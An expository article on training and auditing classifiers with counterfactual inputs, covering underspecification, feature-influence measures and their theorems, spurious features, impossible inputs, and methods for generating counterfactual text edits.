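# Training classifiers on counterfactual inputs

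## What counterfactual inputs are and why ordinary training neglects them

A classifier is a program that assigns one of a fixed set of labels to an input, such as "repay" or "default" to a loan application, or "positive" or "negative" to a film review. Developers usually create one by having a learning algorithm fit a rule to examples whose correct labels they know. A counterfactual input is an existing input with one chosen part changed and the rest left as it was, such as a loan application with only the income raised. Auditors use counterfactual inputs to find out what a classifier relies on, and developers add them to the training data to make the classifier more reliable. Both face the difficulty that standard training does very little to constrain how a classifier treats inputs unlike those in its data.

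### Average error and the credit example

Most classifiers come out of empirical risk minimisation. Given N examples x₁, …, x_N with labels y₁, …, y_N, the algorithm looks for a classifier h that makes the average error on them small:

average error = (1/N) · Σ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here the loss ℓ is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one (practical algorithms minimise a smoother substitute). The examples come from the data distribution, the source of ordinary inputs. As N grows, the average approaches the expected error, which is the sum over possible inputs x of P(x) times the chance that h gets x wrong, where P(x) is the frequency of x. Mislabelling an input adds 0.2 to the expected error if that input makes up a fifth of the data, and nothing if it never occurs. Developers check the result on held-out examples, but these come from the same distribution, so the check also misses errors on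 inputs that never occur there. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) treats it as true by definition that an objective measuring error on in-domain data leaves performance elsewhere unspecified.

*Supervising Feature Influence* (Sen, Mardziel and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the consequence with a lender whose applicants' age and income move together. The paper plots the applicants as points and draws three rules across them, one that uses only income, one that uses only age and one that uses a weighted mix. All three make nearly the same predictions for these applicants. With only two values per feature, the example fits in a small table. Suppose half the applicants are young with low incomes and default, and the other half are old with high incomes and repay.

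| | Low income | High income |
|---|---|---|
| **Young** | 50% of applicants. Both rules refuse. | No applicants. Income rule approves, age rule refuses. |
| **Old** | No applicants. Income rule refuses, age rule approves. | 50% of applicants. Both rules approve. |

Both rules classify every real applicant correctly, and a million more applicants of the same sort would not distinguish them. Two further rules fit just as well: approve only people who are both old and well paid, or approve anyone who is either. A rule can approve or reject each of the two empty cells, so 2² = 4 rules fit the data. A straight-line boundary can express all four, so restricting the lender to a very simple type of model would not rule any of them out. More features make the problem worse. Ten yes/no features give 1,024 cells, and if the data fill 1,000 of these, the remaining 24 leave 2²⁴ rules, about 17 million,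 with identical accuracy.

Telling the income rule from the age rule requires an example from an empty cell of the table. If we raise a young, low-income applicant's income and keep the age the same, the income rule approves the applicant but the age rule still refuses. The rule for making the change (here, "set income to high, touch nothing else") is an intervention. The original applicant is the seed example, and the young high earner is the counterfactual input. Its correct label may differ from the seed example's, but the table doesn't show whether it does. Sen and colleagues compare the procedure to breeding mice with altered genes to learn what a gene does. The difference is that the classifier has had no exposure to such altered examples, a problem they call "covariate shift in causal testing".

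When several rules fit the data equally well, something other than the data determines which one a classifier learns. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many classifiers that do equally well on held-out data. Which one it returns is arbitrary and can depend on the random seed that sets the starting weights. They found evidence of underspecification in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records.

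Simple models have this problem too. Bensmail (2025), in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, fitted 10,000 logistic-regression classifiers to tell tumours from normal tissue by gene activity, varying the strength of a penalty on large weights. The mean accuracy of strongly and weakly penalised classifiers differed by only 0.21 percentage points, yet the gene HMGCS2 ranked among the 50 most important in 73 of 100 data splits under strong penalties and in none under weak ones. For neural networks, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 networks that differed only in sources of randomness such as the starting weights or the order of the data. Networks of similar accuracy often put an input in the same class while apparently using different features. This evidence is weaker because it relies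 on methods that estimate each feature's contribution, and Apicella and colleagues make no causal claim about the networks' inner workings.

### Three kinds of counterfactual input

With tabular data, the usual intervention replaces one feature by a random draw from all the values which that feature takes in the data, independently of everything else in the row. Applying it to the whole data distribution gives a counterfactual distribution. In the credit example, redrawing income puts a quarter of the inputs in each of the four cells, so half of them land where no applicant has ever been. (How often the classifier's output changes under such a redraw is its feature influence, which the next section defines and measures.)

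Redrawing income to match the applicant's age avoids the impossible-looking cases, but it can give age credit for a decision in which it played no part. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) show this in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, using a two-feature case with exactly the probabilities in the table. The income rule ignores age, and its average output is 1/2 if an approval counts as 1. An analyst who knows only that an applicant is old could fill in the income in two ways. If the analyst uses the income that usually goes with old age, the expected output rises to 1, and age wrongly gets credit. If the analyst fills in income at random, the expected output stays at 1/2 and age correctly gets no credit, but some of the resulting cases fall in the table's empty cells. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes the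 same choice and finds problems with both options. Respecting the correlations, for instance, requires an extra model of how the features are related.

*Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) raises a different objection, based on fairness. It calls flipping a protected attribute such as race with all else fixed a critical flaw, because postcode, occupation and schooling vary with that attribute for historical reasons. The paper instead compares real people from different groups who have similar finances. The objection is sound when the question is whether a lender discriminates, because a lender that does so through postcodes would pass a test that flips only the race field. Janzing and colleagues, however, intervene on the numbers that go into the program and make no claim about the person those numbers describe. Changing the age field alone is the right experiment for finding out whether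 a classifier uses that field.

For images and text, analysts often remove part of the input by blacking out pixels or replacing a word with a placeholder. If the prediction changes, they infer that the missing part mattered. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) gives a case where this inference fails. A network correctly detected a tumour in a brain scan, but classified the scan as healthy after parts of the image unrelated to the tumour were masked, even though the tumour was still visible. Such errors are consistently biased towards one class, so averaging over many masked images does not cancel them out.

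Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, illustrate the cause with an extreme example. A developer trains BERT, a language network, to judge the sentiment of single words, and an analyst then replaces each word with the placeholder. Every counterfactual input is then just the placeholder, which never occurred in the training data. The network's output for it therefore cannot come from those data and must come largely from the network's initial state and the training settings. Hase and colleagues concede that there is no ambiguity for one particular trained network, since changing the input changed the output. But they object that people read an explanation as an account of what the network learned, and this network had no data from which to learn about the placeholder.

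The remaining kind is a minimal edit meant to flip the label. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to revise film reviews so that the opposite label applied, while keeping the text coherent and avoiding unnecessary changes. One worker changed a scene from the "worst ever" to the "wildest ever" and raised the rating from three stars to eight. Kaushik and colleagues did the same for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it or does neither. If the premise describes students in a lecture hall, the hypothesis "Students are indoors" follows from it, and the edited hypothesis "Students are on the soccer field" contradicts it.

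*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) uses similar edits for testing and distinguishes them from adversarial examples, which change the classifier's answer but not the correct label. A label-flipping edit changes the correct label, and the test is whether the classifier's answer changes to match. The person who makes the edit also supplies the label. Someone who redraws an applicant's income at random must get a label for the result from a labeller, which may be a person, another model or an experiment.

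### Robust and spurious features

A classifier should use robust features rather than spurious ones. In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Joshi and He (2021) call a feature robust if its relation to the label stays the same in training and in use, and spurious if that relation can change. Kaushik and colleagues define the term causally, calling an association spurious if intervening on the feature would not change the label. For example, a beach in the background predicts a seagull, but changing the background would not change what kind of bird is in the picture.

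Joshi and He also show why ordinary data cannot distinguish robust features from spurious ones. In their model, the label is +1 or −1, and each feature is drawn from a bell curve whose centre depends on the label. Both kinds of feature behave the same way in the training data. For example, with one feature of each kind, both with variance 1 and centres at +1 and −1, least-squares regression gives both the same weight, 1/3. The resulting classifier is right 92% of the time on data like its training data, while a classifier that used only the robust feature would be right 84% of the time. If the spurious feature later loses its link to the label, so that its centre is 0 for both labels, the two-feature classifier's accuracy drops to 76%. If the link reverses, it drops to 50%. The classifier that uses only the robust feature stays at 84% in both cases.

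This case is harder than the credit table, where both rules fit the data equally well. Here the spurious feature raises accuracy by eight points for as long as the correlation lasts, so a training procedure that minimises average error will use it. D'Amour and colleagues give a medical example, a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around lesions they already judged cancerous.

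Text datasets can easily lack some combinations of feature and label. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) filters restaurant reviews to keep only positive ones that mention ambiance and negative ones that do not. A model trained on the remaining 4,038 reviews learns to predict that any review mentioning ambiance is positive. Similar gaps occur without deliberate filtering. Gardner and colleagues point to SNLI, a standard collection of sentence pairs for natural language inference, in which the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in a hypothesis that follows from its premise. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) measures how well such wording predicts the label. A small network that saw only the hypotheses, and so could not do the actual task, reached 61.6% accuracy, compared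 with 33.3% for guessing. The same network with both sentences reached 89.4%.

The 61.6% figure shows that the data contain a shortcut, but not that a network given both sentences uses it. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) report in *UNMASK* that in MNLI, a similar dataset, the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears. To test whether classifiers rely on such surface patterns, they had a language model edit them out while preserving the relation between the sentences, then checked whether the prediction changed. Nine of ten candidate patterns influenced BERT, but only six influenced RoBERTa, a closely related model trained on the same examples.

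### Active learning

Labels cost money, and active learning is a family of methods for making the best use of a labelling budget. The algorithm trains on a few labelled examples, uses an acquisition rule to choose which further inputs would be most informative, obtains their labels and trains again. The most common rule, according to *LLM on a Budget* (2025), is uncertainty sampling, which picks the input for which the current classifier's prediction is least certain. Other rules pick inputs on which several classifiers' predictions differ, or inputs that differ from those already labelled. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) distinguishes three settings: the algorithm may choose from a fixed pool of unlabelled inputs, decide on each item of a stream as it arrives, or synthesise new inputs to be labelled. A pool of real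 applicants contains no young high earners, so no acquisition rule can select one from it. Counterfactual inputs belong to the synthetic setting, and *From Selection to Generation* (2025) describes the field as moving towards that setting now that language models can write new queries on demand. Sen and colleagues supplement the usual labeller with an auditor, who examines which features influence the classifier and names the one to vary next.

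The phrase "counterfactual learning" also refers to a different problem, learning a classifier for a whole population from logged records that some policy has selected, such as treatment results only for the patients whom doctors chose to treat. Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi (2019) study this problem in *The Label Complexity of Active Learning from Observational Data*.

### Better predictions and trustworthy audits

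Correlations can change, for example if the lender opens a branch where young people earn well. These applicants would fill the empty top-right cell, and the age rule would refuse them all. The refusals would be mistakes if the applicants would have repaid, which the old data could not show. A few labelled counterfactual inputs might have shown whether such applicants repay before the branch opened. They might equally have shown that age does help predict repayment. Sen and colleagues accept that extra labels can confirm a suspicious influence as well as remove it.

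The other use is in audits and explanations, and the law requires explanations for some credit decisions. A US lender that refuses credit must state its principal reasons, under a rule that dates from 1976 and is meant partly to discourage discrimination. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) notes that these reasons must "relate only to those factors actually scored" and that the lender may not leave out a principal one. In Europe, a mobile operator turned away an Austrian customer because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the customer was entitled to an explanation good enough to challenge the decision (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025). NYU's *Explaining Credit Scores*, a commentary on the ruling, suggests that a consumer might want to know how a different number of credit cards would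 change the score, which is a question about a counterfactual input.

Such questions can uncover things that can't be seen from accuracy alone. *Discover, Falsify, Revise* (2026) describes an automated audit of programs that predict how cells respond to a chemical compound. One high-scoring program gave exactly the same predictions when the auditors swapped the compound for another. But an audit's reliability depends on how the classifier behaves on the audit's inputs. Sridhar and colleagues warn that a dishonest developer can exploit this by building a model so that tests with unfamiliar inputs don't detect its use of race or gender.

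An audit can mislead even when nobody is dishonest. The lender with the income rule and the lender with the age rule refuse the same people today, but they must give different reasons in their refusal letters. Sen and colleagues note that income may be a justifiable ground where age is not. If a random seed decided which rule the lender got, retraining on the same data could change the stated reason for every refusal without changing any decisions.

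## Measuring how far training leaves behaviour open

An auditor who suspects that a lender's classifier uses age cannot try every possible change to an application, so they must first choose which changes to test. D'Amour and colleagues start from a "contract", an explicit statement of how the classifier should behave, and then look for a stress test that could show it to be false. For example, the contract might be "Age plays no part in the decision", and the auditor could test it by changing only each applicant's age. Their stress tests compare accuracy between groups of real cases, measure accuracy on data from a changed source, or alter individual inputs to see how the output responds. In the credit example, comparing groups would not show whether the classifier uses age, because the income rule and the age rule both classify every young and every old applicant correctly. Data from a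 changed source would have to include young high earners or old low earners, and the lender has never had applicants of either kind. The auditor can alter individual inputs using only the applications already on file.

*Revisiting Rashomon* (2021), a later commentary on this work, gives examples of changes that should make no difference, such as the gender of a pronoun or the time of day in a medical record. Copies of a classifier trained from different random starting weights performed nearly equally on ordinary test data, but their results varied more on such stress tests, sometimes about ten times as much. An auditor can also find interventions worth testing by training a few copies and looking for changes on which they disagree.

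### Feature influence

Sen and colleagues measure a classifier's reliance on a feature with a quantity they call Average Unary QII. QII stands for quantitative input influence, a family of measures that Datta, Sen and Zick introduced in 2016. For a classifier h and a feature f, the formula is

influence of f on h = P( h(X) ≠ h(X′) )

Here X is a random input from the data distribution, and X′ is the counterfactual input made from it by redrawing f at random. To estimate the influence, the auditor picks a row at random, replaces its value of f with the value from another random row, and checks whether the output changes. The auditor repeats this many times, and the estimate is the share of repetitions in which the output changes. With 10,000 independent repetitions, its standard error is at most half a percentage point. The procedure needs no labels and no access to the classifier's inner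 workings.

In the credit example, half of all age redraws leave the applicant's age unchanged. The other half switch it between young and old, which always changes the age rule's output. Age therefore has an influence of 1/2 on the age rule and 0 on the income rule, although both rules fit the data perfectly. The other two rules that fit the data fall in between. The rule that requires an applicant to be both old and well paid changes its output only when a redraw makes an old applicant young, which happens a quarter of the time.

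| Rule | Influence of age | Influence of income | Correct on counterfactual inputs, if income alone decides repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve high incomes | 0 | 1/2 | 100% |
| Approve the old | 1/2 | 0 | 50% |
| Approve if old and well paid | 1/4 | 1/4 | 75% |
| Approve if old or well paid | 1/4 | 1/4 | 75% |

The result reflects explicit use of a feature, not indirect use through correlated features, as *Latent Factor Interpretations for Collaborative Filtering* (2017) points out. The auditor would have to redraw the postcode to catch a lender that uses it as a stand-in for age.

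Permutation importance, an older and more common measure, shuffles a feature's column in much the same way but records how much accuracy falls against the original labels. Accuracy can change only where the output changes, so it never falls by more than the influence. It can fall by much less, because some changed outputs may correct wrong answers.

### Why equally accurate classifiers can differ in influence

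Sen and colleagues prove that the credit example generalises. Let R be a rarely reached region of inputs, where a random input falls with probability at most ε. Let γ be the probability that redrawing f moves an input from outside R into R. By Theorem 1, for any classifier h with two possible outputs, there are classifiers h₁ and h₂ that each disagree with h on at most a fraction ε of the data, where the influence of f is at least γ/2 on h₁ and at most 1 − γ/2 on h₂.

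Their proof averages over every possible way of filling in the outputs inside R. A shorter proof needs only h and one altered copy of it:

1. Let g be the classifier that gives the same output as h outside R and the opposite output inside R. The two disagree only inside R, so they disagree on at most a share ε of the data.
2. Consider a redraw that carries an input from outside R into R. Both classifiers give the same output for the seed example and opposite outputs for the counterfactual input, so the redraw changes the output of exactly one of them.
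3. Such redraws have a total probability of γ. Either h or g must therefore change its output on at least γ/2 of all redraws, which makes its influence at least γ/2.
4. The other classifier keeps its output on at least γ/2 of all redraws, so its influence is at most 1 − γ/2.

In the credit table, R consists of the two empty cells, so ε is 0. Redrawing age moves half the applicants into those cells, so γ is 1/2. Reversing the income rule's decisions in the empty cells produces the age rule, and the two rules' influences, 0 and 1/2, add to γ. R need not be empty. If 1% of applicants fell in those two cells, split evenly between them, ε would be 0.01 and γ would be 0.495, and the theorem would give almost the same bounds.

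The bounds are loose, however. For the credit table, they guarantee one rule with an age influence of at least 1/4 and one with at most 3/4, while the actual range is 0 to 1/2. A single classifier can also satisfy both bounds, as the age rule does, so the theorem does not establish that the age rule has any alternative. Sen and colleagues explain their definition as meaning that a high influence could be lower and a low one higher, but the theorem guarantees this only for influences above 1 − γ/2 or below γ/2. When γ is 0.02, it guarantees one classifier with an influence of at least 0.01 and one with at most 0.99, which is barely informative. If f is independent of the other features, redrawing it does not change the distribution, so γ cannot exceed ε and the theorem provides no useful guarantee.

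The theorem also covers every possible function, including ones that no learning algorithm would return, so only experiments can show that real training goes wrong in this way. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) trained image networks on 60,000 pictures of three coloured digits, in which each digit's hue gave the same information as its shape. The networks made no errors on held-out pictures. When the researchers edited a single digit, the networks contradicted the shape-based label 26% of the time, as often as labels based purely on hue do.

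Khanzadeh and colleagues also prove a related limit on correctness rather than influence. Suppose two rules both fit all the ordinary data but disagree on a share d of the possible interventions. The data cannot distinguish the rules, so any classifier trained on that data alone will be wrong on at least d/2 of the interventions under one of the rules. In the credit table, the income rule and the age rule disagree on half of the redrawn inputs, so any classifier the lender trains could be wrong on at least a quarter of them, even with more data of the same kind.

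### When influences must be close

By Theorem 2, if two classifiers h and h′ disagree on at most a share e₁ of the data and at most a share e₂ of the counterfactual inputs made by redrawing f, then f's influence on h differs from its influence on h′ by at most e₁ + e₂.

A redraw can change one classifier's output and not the other's only if h and h′ disagree on the seed example, the counterfactual input, or both. They disagree on the seed example with probability at most e₁ and on the counterfactual input with probability at most e₂, so they disagree on at least one with probability at most e₁ + e₂.

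The second classifier can be the labeller. Suppose a lender's classifier disagrees with an expert underwriter on 3% of ordinary applications and on 10% of applications with a redrawn age. If the underwriter's decision changes in 5% of redraws, the influence of age on the classifier is at most 5 + 3 + 10 = 18%. If further training cut the disagreement on redrawn applications to 2% without affecting the 3%, the bound would fall to 10%. Sen and colleagues base an active learning algorithm on this result. The bound cannot be improved in general, because the age rule and the income rule reach it exactly. They never disagree on the data but disagree on half of the counterfactual inputs, and their age influences differ by 1/2.

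The converse fails, because two classifiers can have equal influences and still make different decisions. A classifier and its negation, which always gives the opposite answer, disagree on every input, yet every redraw changes both outputs or neither, so all their influences are equal. Ordinary testing would expose a negated classifier at once, but it would not distinguish the last two rules in the table above, which agree on all the data. Each feature also has the same influence on both rules, yet they disagree on every input in the empty cells. A developer who matches a classifier's influences to the labeller's has therefore not shown that the two make the same decisions.

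### What to record before training

Before adding counterfactual inputs to the training data, an auditor should record the influence of each suspect feature, counterfactual accuracy where labels exist, and the share of counterfactual inputs that lie far from the data. Without these figures, nobody can later tell whether the extra training helped.

A feature's measured influence can depend on the particular training run. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) describes a method from Fisher and colleagues that computes a feature's importance for every model of a given type that performs about equally well, then reports the range. In the credit table, the range for age would run from 0 to 1/2, so the data largely fail to determine its influence. For a large network, retraining with several random seeds takes less computation, but it may understate the range because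 the training algorithm may never reach some of the classifiers that fit the data.

Measuring counterfactual accuracy requires labels, but a small labelled sample is enough for a rough bound. If the classifier makes no errors on 300 randomly chosen counterfactual inputs, its error rate on that intervention is below about 1% with 95% confidence. The direction of the errors is also worth recording. If income alone decides repayment, the last two rules in the table are both right on 75% of counterfactual inputs, but one wrongly refuses young high earners and the other wrongly approves old low earners.

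The auditor can find the share of inputs far from the data by measuring each counterfactual input's distance to its nearest training example and comparing it with the same distances for held-out real inputs. Suppose only 1% of real inputs exceed the cut-off distance, and redrawing age moves 40% of inputs from within the cut-off to beyond it. Theorem 1 then applies with ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.4, so some classifier that matches the current one on at least 99% of ordinary inputs has an age influence of 0.2 or more. If the auditor measured 0.05 for the current classifier, the data did not force its age influence to be that low. The auditor has to choose the cut-off by judgement. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2022), in *Variable importance without impossible data*, warn that there is no reliable way to say exactly where a distribution's support ends.

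The record should also state how the auditor redrew the feature, because redrawing it at random and redrawing it to match the other features are guaranteed to give the same results only when the features are independent. Sarpong and Commey (2026) surveyed 105 works in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and concluded that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method". They want every result reported with its assumptions.

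### Influence measured on impossible inputs

Many researchers object to measuring anything on impossible inputs. Mase and colleagues note that mixing values from different rows of a dataset can produce a person who finished high school before being born, or a patient whose systolic blood pressure is below the diastolic. They consider predictions for such inputs unreliable at best and potentially meaningless.

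Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, show how this can distort a ranking. They simulated an outcome that was a weighted sum of ten features, two of which had a correlation of 0.9. In random forests and neural networks, permutation importance ranked the correlated pair above three other features with the same weight, and often above one with a larger weight. When the features were all independent, the ranking was correct. In a second simulation, only one of two correlated features affected the outcome, but shuffling the other still changed a random forest's predictions. In regions without data, a forest averages over the training examples that its splits group with the new point, and both features affect that grouping.

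Simple models can do worse than complex ones on unusual combinations of features. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026), Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues fitted a linear regression with interaction terms to house prices around Boston. The most important feature appeared to be the share of land zoned for large lots, with a permutation importance of about 220, more than twice the variance of the prices. When the researchers allowed only shuffles that preserved this feature's relation to the others, its importance fell to 0.72. SHAP, another common importance measure, was calculated using a predicted price of −1000 for a house worth 8.8 (both in thousands of dollars). A random forest on the same data was much less affected. Hooker and Mentch had found linear models safe, but their models had no interaction terms, which multiply features together and can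 produce enormous values for unusual combinations.

These experiments show that permutation importance can be wrong about a feature's effect on the outcome, but not that it is wrong about the feature's effect on the classifier's predictions. In Hooker and Mentch's second simulation, the feature that had no effect on the outcome still affected the forest's predictions in the empty corners. Janzing and colleagues use this distinction to defend random redrawing, and the only causal assumption they need is that the numbers entered into the program cause its output.

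Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right choice depends on the purpose. They trained a classifier to predict defaults on LendingClub loans, ranked the features for each applicant by importance, and set up to ten of them to their average values in that order. The predicted risk of default fell much further when the ranking came from random redrawing than when it came from a method that respects correlations. But in a simulated search for the 40 genes, out of 1,000, that determined response to a drug, the method that respects correlations found more of the right genes, because it spread credit over genes that carry similar information. The loan test measures changes in the classifier's predictions, not whether applicants would in fact repay, so it fits the auditor's question, which is about the classifier.

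The proposed remedies also have drawbacks for auditors. Shuffling a feature only in ways that fit the others, as Borgonovo and colleagues recommend, measures the information that no other feature supplies. In the credit table, age and income determine each other, so such a shuffle never changes anything, and both features get an influence of zero under all four rules. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) keeps the intervention but confines it to the neighbourhood of the data. In the credit table, that would leave only the two occupied cells, where all four rules agree. Mase and colleagues prefer a measure that uses only real cases. It can assign importance to a feature that the classifier never receives, which they consider an advantage when studying racial bias in a program that does not take race as an input. However, it would not tell an auditor which features the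 program uses. Hase and colleagues would instead change the classifier by including the altered inputs in its training.

The objection does limit what a high influence can prove. Mase and colleagues call permutation importance a "one way diagnostic" because a low value is convincing, but a high one may only reflect erratic behaviour far from the data. Feature influence has the same weakness. An auditor can reduce it by reporting separately how often the output changes on counterfactual inputs near the data and on those far away. Changes that occur only on distant inputs show that the classifier is sensitive to the feature there, but not that the feature drives decisions about typical applicants.

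Some distant inputs are also not worth examining because they could never occur. The lender's records contain no young high earners, but one could apply tomorrow, so the classifier's answer matters and a correct label exists. An applicant who graduated before birth cannot exist, so no labeller could say whether that person would repay. Mase and colleagues think it is extremely hard to tell possible inputs from impossible ones using only a sample of data. People who know the subject can often write rules that catch some of the impossible ones, such as requiring a graduation date to come after a birth date, and discard the inputs that break these rules before measuring influence or paying for labels.

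## Making counterfactual inputs that vary enough

An auditor can make a counterfactual loan application by replacing one number in a table, but a person or program has to write a counterfactual text, usually with many possible changes to choose from. The choice affects what a classifier can learn. In an example from Joshi and He, the premise describes a lady standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. The hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something" follows from it. An editor can make the hypothesis false by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If every editor changes the verb, a classifier trained on their edits can learn to compare only verbs, and will then miss a wrong number.

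### Why editing too few features can do harm

Joshi and He explain the risk with their linear model, in which least-squares regression gave a robust and a spurious feature the same weight, 1/3. Call the robust feature's weight r and the spurious feature's weight s. With centres at +1 and −1 and a variance of 1, each feature's average square is 1² + 1 = 2, and its average product with the label, or with the other feature, is 1. The weights of 1/3 are the solution of

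2r + s = 1 and r + 2s = 1

Now suppose an editor makes one counterfactual input from each example by moving the robust feature two units towards the opposite class and reversing the label. A positive example with the values (1.3, 0.8) becomes a negative one with (−0.7, 0.8). In the combined data the robust feature still follows the label, but every spurious value appears once with each label, so the spurious feature's average product with the label is 0. Its average product with the robust feature is also 0, because the +1 from the seed examples cancels the −1 from the edited ones. The equations become

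2r = 1 and 2s = 0

so the weights are 1/2 and 0. The classifier now ignores the spurious feature, and the editor did not even need to know that it existed.

Unfortunately, the same cancellation applies to any robust feature that the editor leaves unchanged. Its values also appear equally often with both labels, so the regression gives it no weight, just as it gives none to a spurious feature.

Whether the edits still help depends on how much of the robust information they cover. Proposition 1 in Joshi and He measures this coverage by a, the sum of the squared centres of the edited features. It assumes that the same sum is 1 over all the robust features and 1 over all the spurious ones. It compares classifiers on test data in which the spurious features are pure noise. The error is the average squared difference between a classifier's score and the score of an ideal classifier trained on the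 robust features alone. According to the proposition, training without edits gives an error of 1/6, and training with incomplete edits gives a larger error if a is below (1 + √13)/6, or about 0.767.

That threshold comes from a slip in the proof, and the correct value is 1/2. To see this, multiply each robust feature by its centre. Let u be the sum of these products over the edited features, and v the sum over the unedited ones. The ideal score is (u + v)/2, while the classifier trained on incomplete edits ignores v and gives a score of u/(1 + a). Under the stated assumptions, the average of (u + v)² is 2, the average of u² is a + a², and the average of uv is a(1 − a). Expanding the squared gap gives

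error = 1/2 + a/(1 + a) − 2a/(1 + a) = (1 − a) / (2(1 + a))

which exceeds 1/6 exactly when a is below 1/2. The proof in the appendix has a in place of 2a/(1 + a), because it leaves out the average of uv. That would be right if the edited and unedited features were unrelated, but both follow the label. The main conclusion survives: editing a small enough share of the robust features is worse than editing none.

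The table works this out for four equally informative robust features.

| Robust features edited | Error | Error by the published formula | Accuracy on the test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No counterfactual inputs | 0.167 | 0.167 | 76% |
| 1 of 4 | 0.300 | 0.450 | 69% |
| 2 of 4 | 0.167 | 0.333 | 76% |
| 3 of 4 | 0.071 | 0.179 | 81% |
| 4 of 4 | 0 | 0 | 84% |

Accuracy breaks even at the same point as the corrected error. By the published formula, even editing three of the four features would be slightly worse than training without edits. The comparison also depends on whether the spurious features keep their link to the label. If that link reverses, the classifier trained without edits drops to 50% accuracy, and editing even one of the four features is an improvement.

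Changing one robust feature per example works almost as well as changing all of them, as long as the edits vary in which feature they change. Suppose there are two equally informative robust features, and half the edits change only the first while half change only the second. The regression then gives each robust feature a weight of 0.26 and the spurious feature a weight of −0.09. Accuracy on the test data is 83%, compared with 76% if all the edits change the same feature. This calculation is valid only if each edit reverses the correct label, which is realistic for the pizza example, where a wrong number makes the hypothesis false whatever the verb. Joshi and He also found in experiments on real text that training on one edit type could lower accuracy on others.

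### Redrawn values and templates

Redrawing a column is the natural method for tables. It takes almost no effort and covers every value the feature takes, but it varies only one feature at a time. Suppose four yes/no features always agree in the data, so that every applicant has all four or none. Redrawing one feature can produce the eight combinations in which one feature disagrees with the other three, but not the six that split two against two. An auditor who cares about those six has to redraw two features together.

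The closest equivalent for text is a template, a fixed rule for replacing one piece of wording. Templates work well when the feature appears in a predictable place and takes only a few forms. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to judge whether a solution to a maths problem was correct. After each solution they added one of three sentences, saying that the writer thought the solution was correct, thought it was incorrect, or was unsure. Replacing that sentence with another of the three changes only the stated opinion, so the solution and its label stay the same.

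Most features of text are harder to isolate. Balashankar, Wang and colleagues point out in *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals* (2023) that a set of templates contains a fixed number of assumptions about how sentences and their labels can vary. For example, a rule that inserts a harmless-looking phrase might turn "This movie is great" into "This movie is supposed to be great". If the rule also copies the old positive label, it adds a labelling error to the training data.

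### Edits by people

People can make edits that depend on the meaning of a whole passage, so they are a good choice when an edit has to reverse the label. But they tend to make some kinds of edits far more often than others. Joshi and He sorted the examples in Kaushik and colleagues' natural language inference collection by edit type. Editors had replaced a short phrase in 2,760 examples, but had changed a negation in only 200 and a number or quantity in 344. In a similar collection for yes/no questions about a passage, editors had changed a negation in 683 examples and deleted words in only 44.

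Workers' habits can also create new spurious features. If workers usually produce contradictions by inserting "not", "not" predicts contradiction in the edited data. *AutoCAD* (2022) cites this lack of variety, and the time and expense of manual editing, as reasons to generate edits automatically.

### Controlled text generators

Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021), in *Polyjuice*, built a generator that lets the user choose what kind of change to make to a sentence and where to make it. They further trained GPT-2, an early language model, on 186,451 pairs of similar sentences, each labeled with a code for the type of change. The user enters a sentence and can add one of eight codes, as well as blanks where the new words should go. Polyjuice supplies the code or blanks if the user leaves them out. The table shows how each code can change "A dog is embraced by the woman."

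| Edit type | What changes | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | A negation | A dog is not embraced by the woman. |
| Quantifier | A number or quantity | Three dogs are embraced by the woman. |
| Shuffle | The position of phrases | A woman is embraced by the dog. |
| Lexical | One word, for another of the same grammatical kind | A dog is attacked by the woman. |
| Resemantic | A short phrase, with the other structure intact | A dog is wrapped in a blanket. |
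| Insert | An added word or phrase | A dog is embraced by the little woman. |
| Delete | A removed word or phrase | A dog is embraced. |
| Restructure | The grammatical structure | A dog is hugging the woman. |

For types such as negation and insertion, the control codes raised the rate at which Polyjuice made the requested change by as much as 42%. Polyjuice discards results that GPT-2 rates as far less probable than the original sentence, but some odd ones remain. Crowd workers thought a native speaker had probably written 86% of the edited inference sentences, 78% of the film-review sentences and 76% of the questions.

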